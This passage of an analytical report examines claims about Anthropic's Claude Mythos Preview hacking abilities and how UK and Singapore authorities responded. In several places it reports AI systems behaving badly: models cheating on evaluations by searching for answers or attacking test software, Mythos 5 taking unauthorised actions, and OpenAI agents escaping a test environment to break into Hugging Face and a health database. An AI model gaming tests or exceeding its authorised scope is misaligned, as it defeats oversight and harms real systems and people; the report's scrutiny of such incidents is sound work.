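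Of the 40 entries, 28 concerned Firefox, and 22 of those had appeared on 24 February, the day Anthropic's staff first got Mythos Preview, so an older model almost certainly found them. Garrity, who tracks such records for a living, also listed the OpenBSD and FFmpeg bugs as still awaiting patches, although Anthropic had said both were fixed.

On 9 April the catalogue listed a critical flaw in wolfSSL, software that billions of devices use to secure their connections. The flaw should have interested bank supervisors, because an attacker could have used it to set up a fake bank website that looked entirely genuine to the customer. Anthropic later confirmed that Mythos Preview had found the flaw and written an exploit for it.

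Anthropic published its first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), on 22 May, halfway through the promised 90 days. It said its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had identified 23,019 possible flaws.

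On the same day, Anthropic opened a public dashboard to track what happened to the open-source findings. By then it had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 97, according to figures Coopersmith (2026) relayed to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws, of which 5,087 had been reported and 629 fixed.

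These later figures support the claim that the company's models had found thousands of real flaws. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Anthropic had engaged those firms, but the 629 fixes came from maintainers who had no reason to favor the company. The totals include flaws found by other Claude models, and some of the confirmed flaws were already known. The dashboard also covers only open-source software, so it can't be used to check what Mythos Preview found in Windows or macOS.

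The claim about severity has held up less well. The contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings on 89% of the first 198 reports. Reviewers later checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and put only 62% of them in those categories. Maintainers were more sceptical still. In a second article, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own work, but they also know best how people use it.

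Garrity also found discrepancies within Anthropic's own records. Nearly five months into the project, the dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws, while the detailed list behind it showed 202. The security technologist Bruce Schneier had complained earlier that there was "something fishy about the data". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he objected that the company withheld the details and expected people to trust it.

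Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. The slow pace of repairs therefore does not show that the flaws were imaginary. It did limit what a supervisor could achieve by telling banks to install patches faster, because there was no patch for most of the flaws Anthropic had found.

### The curl test

The most widely quoted sceptic was Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. He was due to get access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation but never did, so someone who had access scanned curl for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* that his team agreed with one, of low severity, and found that three were false alarms and the other was an ordinary bug. He concluded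 that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing".

Stenberg's evidence was narrower than that conclusion. Few programs have had as much scrutiny as curl, and other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in it over the previous eight to ten months, so a new tool had fewer easy flaws left to find. He allowed that the model might do better on other software.

Curl had more flaws, though. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that a later update fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project. The security company AISLE had found several of them with its own AI system. Either that system was better at finding flaws in curl, or a single scan with Mythos Preview was too brief a test.

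Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects has since found what Stenberg called one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. In November the same service sent him 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, his team accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Anthropic has not told him which model the service uses, so neither result is much evidence of what Mythos Preview can do.

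### Epoch AI's review

The research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in June. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate abilities and reaches a different conclusion about each.

On exploitation, Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and plotted each model's score against its date. Scores had risen along a fairly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, so on past trends a model this capable would have appeared around November 2026. The 90% interval is wide, at 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

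The index is not fully independent, because some of its scores came from the developers' own reports. One of the benchmarks behind the jump, a test on financial contracts that run as software, was Anthropic's own, and Anthropic had supported the development of two others, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. But Mythos Preview also made a large gain on the simulated networks of Britain's AI Security Institute, which Anthropic did not design. The jump in exploitation ability looks real, though its exact size is uncertain.

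Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. No benchmark for that skill was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it counted published vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations instead. Those of high or critical severity were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given out up to $100 million in credits for this kind of search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's advantage was probably more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws mattered. That can still help defenders, because people have to check every report.

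Anthropic's researchers later also emphasized exploit development. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the model's skill at building exploits a "step-change" and one of the main reasons for the limited release. The figure that made headlines in April, thousands of zero-days, measured the model's ability to find vulnerabilities, where its lead is harder to establish.

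### Could small models do the same?

AISLE, which competes with Anthropic in this market, made the best technical case against the April claims. Its researchers extracted the relevant code for the flaws Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models they tried, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, spotted the FreeBSD flaw, according to AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*.

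The obvious objection is that AISLE had already done the hardest part of the search, since a flaw is far easier to find in a short extract than among millions of lines. The small models also often reported flaws that were not there. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* counted 12 false alarms in 18 trials. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that AISLE asked its models to reason about exploits but not to build any.

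AISLE answered part of this in *System Over Model*, which describes a tool that runs small models across a whole codebase without anyone pointing them to the flaw. It reports that the tool found the FreeBSD flaw repeatedly. AISLE did not claim that the tool had rediscovered the OpenBSD bug. These results fit quite well with Epoch AI's conclusion that cheaper models could already find many serious flaws, but that turning those flaws into reliable attacks remained much harder.

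For a supervisor, this changes the reason for concern more than its degree. If small models that anyone can download could find serious flaws in April, banks were already exposed to attackers who used them, and Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview could not protect anyone from that. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that urged governments to treat Mythos as a national security risk, noted in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) that Opus 4.6 had already brought a notable jump in hacking ability in February. That release prompted no comparable meeting at the Treasury.

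### How long the lead lasted

Some commentators thought GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview almost immediately. Epoch AI attributed this partly to a mix-up between versions, since some testers had used an early Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Many of the first comparisons also relied on tests where both models got nearly perfect scores. In June, GPT-5.5 was clearly behind on harder tests.

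Anthropic was the first to surpass Mythos Preview, when it released Mythos 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. In the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3, released in August, beat Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench in the Japanese institute's test.

On 6 October, six months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into a wider programme through which security teams can apply for its most capable models. These include Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic rates at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5. A bank that had failed to get Mythos Preview could now apply for a stronger model.

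## The United Kingdom: a government that tested the model

Anthropic let Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) run Claude Mythos Preview, so the British government could check some of the company's claims itself. AISI published its results within days of the announcement on 7 April 2026, and ministers cited them in a letter to businesses on 15 April. Over the following month, the communications regulator and the financial authorities also issued warnings. All of them described the same jump in ability, but in noticeably different words.

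### What AISI measured

AISI sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four levels by the experience a human would need to complete them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, defines an apprentice as someone with less than a year's experience and an expert as someone who typically has more than ten. No model could complete any expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

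AISI also ran the model on its simulated networks. Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The result depended heavily on how much text AISI let the model process, which was up to 100 million tokens per attempt. *More compute, more capability*, which AISI published in July, reported that no model had finished the range on a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped at 10 million, as it did in many runs with older models, it would have recorded no completions and might have concluded that the model could not carry out the attack.

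Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-style computers that lead to the industrial equipment, so the failure showed little about whether it could attack the equipment itself.

Both ranges lacked defenders and had no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also began with access to the network and instructions to attack it. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had network access. AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems, which was what a large bank, with staff watching its network for intruders, most needed to know.

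A model can also get a high score by cheating, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that runs the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked for cheating, including Mythos Preview, sometimes attempted it. Staff read the transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and as far as they know, no published figure includes a successful cheat. They acknowledge that this may become harder to guarantee as models improve.

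### How much ten attempts can show

Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts, which is too few attempts to estimate its true success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval, the range of rates that fit this result reasonably well, runs from about 6.7% to 65%, assuming that the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. The interval excludes lower rates because they would produce three or more successes less than 2.5% of the time, and higher rates because they would produce three or fewer less than 2.5% of the time.

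Even the bottom of that range would be worrying for a company with no defenders, because an attacker with a 7% chance per attempt has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Against a defended network, the first failed attempt might alert the security team and spoil the others. AISI's test networks had no defenders, so the tests could not measure this effect. For a bank supervisor, that is a bigger problem than the small number of attempts.

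The completions alone are also weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6, which finished none of its ten attempts. If the two models were equally good and had three successes between them, Mythos Preview would have all three by luck about one time in ten. The average number of steps is more useful because it includes every attempt, even the failures. AISI gave no margin of error for those averages, but Mythos Preview's lead of six steps also suggests that it was better.

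In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, because two equally good versions would produce a gap that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, because AISI had never seen any model complete it before.

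Anthropic had also given the newer version to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. The April results that ministers and regulators cited may therefore have understated what those partners could do. AISI noted that a model can improve notably between releases without getting a new name. A supervisor who reads that a safety institute has tested "Mythos Preview" needs to ask which version it tested.

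By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview. The security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts and also found a large improvement. The Decoder reports that the model missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could read the source code. But XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. Both the British tests and XBOW's support the view that Mythos Preview was a real advance, though one that a competitor could soon approach.

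### Four descriptions of the jump

Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, addressed their letter to business leaders in general. Six days later Natalie Black, a director at the communications regulator Ofcom, wrote to operators of essential services (Black 2026, in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*). On 15 May the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, published a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury.

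| Date in 2026 | Who wrote | How they described the ability |
|---|---|---|
| April | AISI | "a step up over previous frontier models" |
| 15 April | Kendall and Jarvis | "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model AISI had assessed |
| 21 April | Ofcom | "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities than any model AISI had assessed |
| 15 May | Bank of England, FCA and Treasury | "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve" |

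The ministers and Ofcom seem to contradict each other, although both were describing AISI's evaluation. AISI's summary gives some support to each, reporting "continued improvement" on the capture-the-flag tasks and "significant improvement" on the simulated attacks. Ofcom's "incrementally" is defensible if Black meant the capture-the-flag tasks, which most directly test the ability to exploit vulnerabilities. The ministers' "substantially" fits the simulated attacks, where Mythos Preview got six steps further on average and was the first to reach the end.

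The ministers' word is the better summary overall, because an attacker has to complete a chain of steps, which is what the ranges test. Black also attributed "incrementally" to AISI, but it does not appear in AISI's post. In the next sentence Black called the same result "a clear escalation in capability", so a telecoms executive could have read the letter as either reassurance or a warning to act urgently.

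The financial authorities' comparison with a skilled practitioner is harder to judge because they applied it to "current frontier AI models" without citing a test. AISI's results support it well for short, self-contained tasks. Mythos Preview solved most tasks at the expert level, one level above what AISI calls practitioner. The evidence is weaker for a complete attack. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours for The Last Ones but did not publish how often human experts succeed at it, and the version of Mythos Preview it tested in April failed seven times in ten.

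The authorities added that models work faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost than people. The claims about speed and scale are easy to believe, because anyone with enough money can run many copies of a model at once. The claim about cost is less certain for long attacks. At the price Anthropic quoted in April, 100 million tokens would cost at least $2,500 before any discount, the same as 20 hours of an expert's time at $125 an hour. Several failed attempts would make the model more expensive than the expert, although attempts that use fewer tokens would cost less.

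More seriously, the later documents from the ministers, Ofcom and the financial authorities all omitted that AISI's networks had no defenders and that the model had started inside them. This omission matters much more for banks and telecoms companies than for the small businesses the ministers were addressing, many of which probably do resemble AISI's weakly defended network. Black did at least link to AISI's evaluation, where readers could find the test's limits.

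Some of the press went further than any official. The trade publication Computing ran the headline *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, though AISI had not used that word in its post. Across headlines and official letters, descriptions of the same ten attempts ranged from incremental to unprecedented.

### "Doubling every 4 months"

In their letter *AI cyber threats*, ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that AISI had assessed that the capabilities of frontier models were "doubling every 4 months, compared to every 8 months previously".

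AISI measures the trend by the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the longest task that a model would complete with a given reliability, such as 80%. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. If that figure doubled every eight months, the best models would reach 32-minute tasks eight months later. The phrase "capabilities are doubling" is imprecise, because a model that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

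The earlier figure in the letter is accurate. AISI's December report gave a doubling time of roughly eight months, which it described as an upper bound. The four-month figure does not match any estimate that AISI published by 15 April or in May. AISI disclosed in May that it had estimated 4.7 months in February, for internal use. That estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single model.

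The ministers may have rounded 4.7 down to four, though the nearest whole number is five. They may also have seen a newer internal estimate that included Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of the 4.7-month trend. Another possible source is METR, a research non-profit that measures the same thing for software engineering. Its results implied a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. No published document shows which explanation is correct.

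Starting from 16 minutes, the old estimate of doubling every eight months gives about 45 minutes after a year. AISI's figure of 4.7 months gives about 94 minutes, and the ministers' figure of four months gives 128. The ministers' result is about a third higher than AISI's, but both are more than double the old one.

The phrase "compared to every 8 months previously" is also somewhat misleading, because it suggests that progress recently doubled in speed. AISI calculated the 4.7-month figure from models released since late 2024, and most of that period had already passed when it made the eight-month estimate in November 2025. AISI does believe that progress has accelerated, but part of the change may come from the choice of period, because the trend in the December report went back to early 2023.

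AISI acknowledged that these estimates are rough. Human experts had been timed on just over a third of the tasks, and AISI relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the test could no longer show the model's limits.

AISI had also limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task, to keep the results comparable with older ones. In July AISI found that, for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper when the limit was 50 million. If the same correction applied to the whole period, a doubling time of 4.7 months would fall to about 2.9. So the ministers misquoted AISI's number, but their figure may have understated how fast the models were improving rather than exaggerated it.

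### What firms had to do

Kendall and Jarvis asked business leaders to have their boards discuss cyber risk at their next meeting and rehearse their response to a serious attack. They recommended Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections against common attacks that exploit weaknesses such as outdated software and weak passwords. They also asked firms to follow the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and join its free Early Warning service. The ministers acknowledged that these were "the same cyber hygiene measures recommended for traditional cyber threats".

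Black told operators to assess the risks from frontier AI and act on them under their existing security duties. Ofcom expected them to follow the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, a standard set of security goals for essential services, and promised to contact them about their progress. The duties the letter referred to were already binding, so operators could not treat the letter as mere advice.

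The financial authorities gave the most detailed instructions. They wanted boards to understand the risk well enough to set strategy, and firms to consider the danger of old systems that suppliers no longer support. Firms should be able to find and fix more vulnerabilities, and do so faster, including those in open-source software and in products they buy. They should also limit what an intruder can reach and be able to recover quickly. In a footnote, the authorities said they did not intend "to introduce new expectations" (FCA).

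This was a sensible response to AISI's finding of a danger to weakly defended systems, which benefit most from basic security. The advice would have been worth following even if Anthropic's claims had turned out to be inflated, since ordinary criminals exploit the same weaknesses. That was an advantage when the evidence was ten attempts on a simulated network.

Basic security was less useful against the many flaws that still had no patch. The financial authorities' advice on containing an intruder and recovering quickly was better suited to this problem. They also recognised that fixing software faster carries risks. A bank that installs an update without testing it properly may cause an outage.

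The reassurance came from the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings together financial firms, the authorities and the NCSC. The Bank of England chairs it jointly with the trade association UK Finance. After meeting on 22 April, the co-chairs said the industry "is prepared for these developments and emerging cyber risks more broadly". They also encouraged firms to use AI in their defences, look for ways to automate their responses, and read guidance from an international information-sharing body, as James (2026) reported for Reuters.

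James mentions no test or measurement behind the word "prepared". The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had said the same month that he saw major cybersecurity risks from Mythos, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Banks can be prepared for a major risk, and admitting publicly that they were not ready could have frightened customers. But the trade association had an obvious interest in reassuring people, and one would normally expect the Bank, as a supervisor, to check such a claim rather than issue it jointly with the industry.

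In its next advice, in June, the group warned that firms might have to cut the time they take to fix vulnerabilities from weeks to days, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). This suggests that "prepared" was a generous description. If firms still had to make that change, they may have had good plans in April but had not yet done much of the work.

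### How independent was the assessment?

Kendall and Jarvis told businesses that AISI gave the government "an independently verified, robust assessment of current capabilities". This was fair in several ways. AISI designed the ranges, ran the tests and decided what to publish, including Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower. It had tested frontier models since 2023, so it could compare the model with its predecessors on the same tasks. Few governments could have made a comparable statement about the model without repeating the company's claims.

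Anthropic made headlines by saying that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in real software. AISI instead tested whether the model could find and exploit weaknesses in systems built for testing. Good results on those tests make Anthropic's claim more believable, but they do not confirm how many flaws the model had found or how serious they were. AISI listed tests on real-world systems as future work.

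AISI also needed Anthropic's permission, and its way of testing requires unusually deep cooperation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), about a July test in which AI agents targeted real people and organisations, explains that as a "trusted testing partner" AISI can switch off the filters that developers use to block hacking. An institute that depends on this kind of access has some reason to avoid upsetting the companies that grant it.

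There is little sign that this has softened AISI's published findings. The same incident report attributes 17 of 19 unauthorised actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to its list of publications, AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models (AISI). It is harder to draw conclusions from the April evaluation, because a strong result suited Anthropic, which was presenting its model as too dangerous to release. AISI could have published that result without risking its access.

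The arrangement proved fragile later in the year, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations got access. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision.

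There is little evidence that Anthropic's reported decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI was a reprisal for AISI's critical report on Mythos 5 the month before. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had also misbehaved in those tests, and OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the Cabinet Office, when asked about Mythos 5.1, pointed to the Astra test and said AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic. British officials reportedly suspected that American companies more broadly were turning protectionist.

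Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent". The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute that relies on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law could require tests before a model is sold in the country, but it would be harder to enforce against a company that keeps its model abroad and does not offer it in Britain, as a developer might do with its most dangerous models.

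Compulsory testing would also not settle what happens after a bad result. In June a member of the House of Lords complained that Anthropic had released two new models even though AISI had found ways round their safeguards before launch. The minister who replied confirmed that AISI had tested the models beforehand. The peer wanted AISI to have the legal power, which it lacks, to delay or prevent a launch in Britain.

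The government has kept the voluntary system for now. Narayan, the AI minister, defended it in August but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. After the White House put a hold on British testing of new American models, Narayan said AISI would keep its pre-release access, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

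## Singapore: a government that could not test it

Singapore had to respond to Claude Mythos Preview without being able to run it. On 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic's announcement, a minister told Parliament that the government had no access to the model and knew of no local bank that did. His answer is in a text from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026). By the end of that day, the authorities had issued two advisories, met the heads of major financial institutions and written to the boards of critical infrastructure companies. The minister also explained how the government judged the model, so outsiders can compare its reasoning with the evidence.

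### The first warnings

The Cyber Security Agency (CSA), which leads Singapore's cyber defences, acted first. Its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) is dated 15 April, the day British ministers wrote to businesses. CSA told organisations that the newest models could "reportedly" cut the time needed to find vulnerabilities and build exploits from months to hours. It saw no indications that anyone was misusing this ability, and it named no model or company.

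"Reportedly" was the right word because CSA could not check the claim. The lack of misuse was not very reassuring while only about 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview.

CSA recommended six immediate steps and twelve longer-term ones. It advised organisations to fix serious known flaws in systems connected to the internet, require a second proof of identity from administrators, and disconnect test systems they could not secure. It also advised them to tighten their cloud settings, remove unnecessary access rights and turn on protection against floods of malicious traffic. The last step has little to do with finding flaws in code, which suggests that CSA drew partly on a standard checklist. The law firm Baker McKenzie told clients that the advisory was not binding but signalled what CSA expected, and suggested that they document their response.

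The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) sent its own advisory to all financial institutions on 17 April. *MAS Advisory on AI-Driven Threats* (2026), a summary by the compliance firm Waystone, reports that MAS was responding to Mythos and GPT-5.4-Cyber, an OpenAI model adapted for defensive security work. MAS expected other developers to follow and warned that access might not stay restricted.

For flaws that have no patch, MAS also suggested temporary protections such as virtual patching, in which a filter blocks attacks until the software maker fixes the flaw. This helps only with flaws the bank knows about, and Anthropic was keeping most of its findings private.

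Three days later, a MAS spokesman said institutions needed to "redouble efforts" on security, as Malay Mail (2026) reported from Bloomberg. On 27 April, the banks' trade association said local banks had improved their monitoring and incident response, according to Reuters' *Association of Banks in Singapore monitoring potential threats from frontier AI models* (2026). MAS had met the chief executives of major financial institutions by 5 May, but public accounts give little detail of what it told them.

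The telecoms regulator also sent an advisory to phone and internet companies. Singapore had a reason to worry about this sector that did not depend on any AI company, because a cyberespionage group known as UNC3886 had attacked all four of the country's major operators in 2025 (Sun, 2026, *Operators of critical services in S’pore must urgently raise defences*).

### The letter to boards

On 5 May CSA wrote to the boards and senior leaders of every owner of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind essential services in 11 sectors, including banking, energy, healthcare and water. David Koh, the Commissioner of Cybersecurity, signed the letter. He warned that the assumptions behind their existing defences "may no longer be valid", according to Oh (2026), in *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats*. Boards were to carry out CSA's immediate technical steps and commission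 a review of five questions:

1. Do the organisation's risk assessments properly account for attackers who use AI?
2. Does it know all its critical systems, and which outside suppliers they depend on?
3. Can it fix vulnerabilities and respond to incidents fast enough?
4. Does it properly control its own use of AI tools?
5. Where could AI strengthen its defences, including by checking its code for flaws?

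Where the review found gaps, managers were to draw up plans to close them and, if necessary, spend more on security.

The second question may be the most useful, because a company cannot patch a system it has forgotten about. The third is the hardest to answer, because Oh mentions no target, such as a maximum number of days to install an urgent fix. Two companies could have patched at very different speeds, and each board could have concluded that its company was fast enough.

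The Online Citizen's *CSA orders critical infrastructure owners to review cybersecurity as AI threats escalate* (2026) treated the letter as an order. Tan Kiat How, the minister who answered in Parliament, said only that the letter set out "clear expectations". He added that CSA could "direct and enforce action where necessary" under the Cybersecurity Act, and that CSA was reviewing infrastructure owners' obligations. CSA does not seem to have used that power in this case. In June, CSA (2026) called the document an open letter and its contents recommendations.

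The Act also covers less than the letter. It regulates designated critical systems, but an intruder may reach them through an ordinary office computer. CSA has separately required infrastructure owners to obtain its Cyber Trust mark, a security certificate that covers the wider organisation, by the end of 2027. Baker McKenzie described the move to mandatory certification on 31 March, a week before Anthropic's announcement, so the requirement was not a response to Mythos.

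### How to judge a model from outside

Louis Chua, a member of parliament, asked whether the government could assess Mythos's ability to find zero-days and, if so, whether it had (MDDI 2026). Tan replied that "without direct access, we cannot test the model ourselves". Singapore instead relied on published evaluations, threat intelligence and its contacts with the major AI labs. It was also working with unnamed partners who had access.

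The published evaluations were the strongest of these sources. Tan did not say which ones he meant, but the results from Britain's AISI were public. Those results covered only systems built for testing, so Singapore still depended on Anthropic and its partners for information about the thousands of flaws in real software.

Threat intelligence, meaning information about what attackers are doing, could provide very little evidence about a model that attackers did not have. Tan gave two examples of AI in real attacks. One was malware, reported by Google in 2025, that used an AI model to rewrite parts of its code to avoid detection. In the other, criminals used a fake video call to trick an employee into transferring $25.6 million. Both are worrying, but neither involved AI finding an unknown vulnerability.

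Singapore's figures for 2025, which CSA published in June, did not show a wave of AI-driven attacks either. Reported phishing attempts fell by 21%, and ransomware cases rose only from 159 to 165. The case for urgency therefore rested mainly on what models would soon make possible, and much of the information about that came from the labs and their partners.

One of Tan's claims probably came from them. He told Parliament that AI could now find vulnerabilities in hours, "sometimes minutes", when expert teams had once needed weeks. Three weeks earlier, CSA had qualified a similar claim with the word "reportedly", which Tan omitted. AISI had not compared the model with human experts at finding unknown flaws in real software, so the figure could not have come from its tests. The claim may well be right for some flaws, but Tan presented it as established without citing a source.

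Tan said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already had comparable abilities and was more widely available. If so, CSA could have tested GPT-5.5 instead, on copies of the software that Singapore's banks and utilities use. The results would have given a rough minimum for what Mythos Preview could do, assuming Mythos was at least as capable. That minimum might have been too low, because OpenAI's filters block some hacking requests and ordinary customers cannot switch them off. Tan said the government was piloting AI security tools, but he did not mention a test of this kind.

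### A continuum or a step change

Tan's main judgement was that the advances in Mythos were "part of a continuum rather than a step change". But three days later Australia's markets regulator, ASIC, told financial firms that frontier models were "a step-change in capability". Singapore's own message was also mixed. On the day Tan spoke, the commissioner told boards that frontier AI had "materially shifted the cyber security baseline" in the past month, according to Computer Weekly's *CSA: Take AI cyber threats to the boardroom*.

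The evidence available that spring reasonably supported Tan, since GPT-5.5 had matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated corporate attack. But "comparable" was too generous, because GPT-5.5 trailed well behind on the harder tests in Epoch AI's June review. The jump in building exploits that Epoch AI found fits either description, because an ability that was already on its way arrived some months early.

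An infrastructure owner has much the same work to do under either description, but on a different schedule. A company that had planned to speed up its patching over the following year needed to do so sooner. The commissioner's warning can also be true if progress was steady, because defences designed for slower attackers eventually fail even when attackers speed up gradually.

Tan's view was convenient for a government without access, since being excluded matters less if the model is not special. That is a reason to check his judgement rather than dismiss it, and two of his forecasts have done fairly well. One was that open models would reach similar capabilities within months. By July, the open-weight Kimi K3 was on average only about five steps behind April's Mythos Preview on the same simulated attack.

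Tan also said that nobody had yet seen AI agents run a whole attack campaign on their own, but that this was "a matter of time". OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents, trying to complete a task, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI software. An OpenAI agent had also breached an Australian health database in June, though this became public only in September. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) describes both cases. Both were attacks on real systems that no person had ordered, though neither was a criminal campaign of the kind Tan had in mind.

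### Whether to name the model

CSA's advisory described a class of models, whereas MAS named Mythos and GPT-5.4-Cyber. CSA's broader wording meant that it did not have to vouch for Anthropic's claims or give the company free publicity, and its advice still applied after Anthropic released the stronger Mythos 5. The wording also avoided suggesting that organisations would be safe as long as one company restricted access to one model.

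Readers of the advisory could not look up the evidence or tell how much had changed since the previous month. A security manager deciding whether to cancel weekend leave needed to know which model had done what, and against what kind of system. CSA's statement about misuse is also hard to check, because "such capabilities" could refer to a restricted model or to tools that criminals had used for years.

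CSA's advisory did not name Mythos, but Singapore Law Watch's *Cybersecurity alert in S’pore as Claude maker Anthropic tests new AI model* connected the two in its headline. CSA could have kept its advice general and added a sentence saying that Anthropic's announcement had prompted it, with a link to AISI's results so that readers could judge the evidence for themselves.

Naming a product is more clearly useful when readers can install it. Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents* reports that CSA named OpenClaw, a freely available AI agent, in another advisory and told organisations how to limit what it could do on their systems. CSA could not give comparable instructions for Mythos Preview, because the organisations reading the April advisory did not have it.

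### Access and new measures by late 2026

Singapore looked for other ways to learn about frontier models. On 12 June it signed an agreement with Microsoft to explore how to test them (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). Microsoft had access to Mythos Preview as a launch partner, but its agreement to exchange methods with Singapore did not give the government permission to run Anthropic's model.

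After a US order in June barred foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, an MP asked how much of a lag behind the frontier Singapore could tolerate. In its written reply of 7 July, the ministry gave no figure, but said Singapore should be "realistic" about access, use several providers and make the most of the models it could get (MDDI, 2026). It said models already available were good enough for most purposes, but listed cybersecurity among the few for which frontier access helped.

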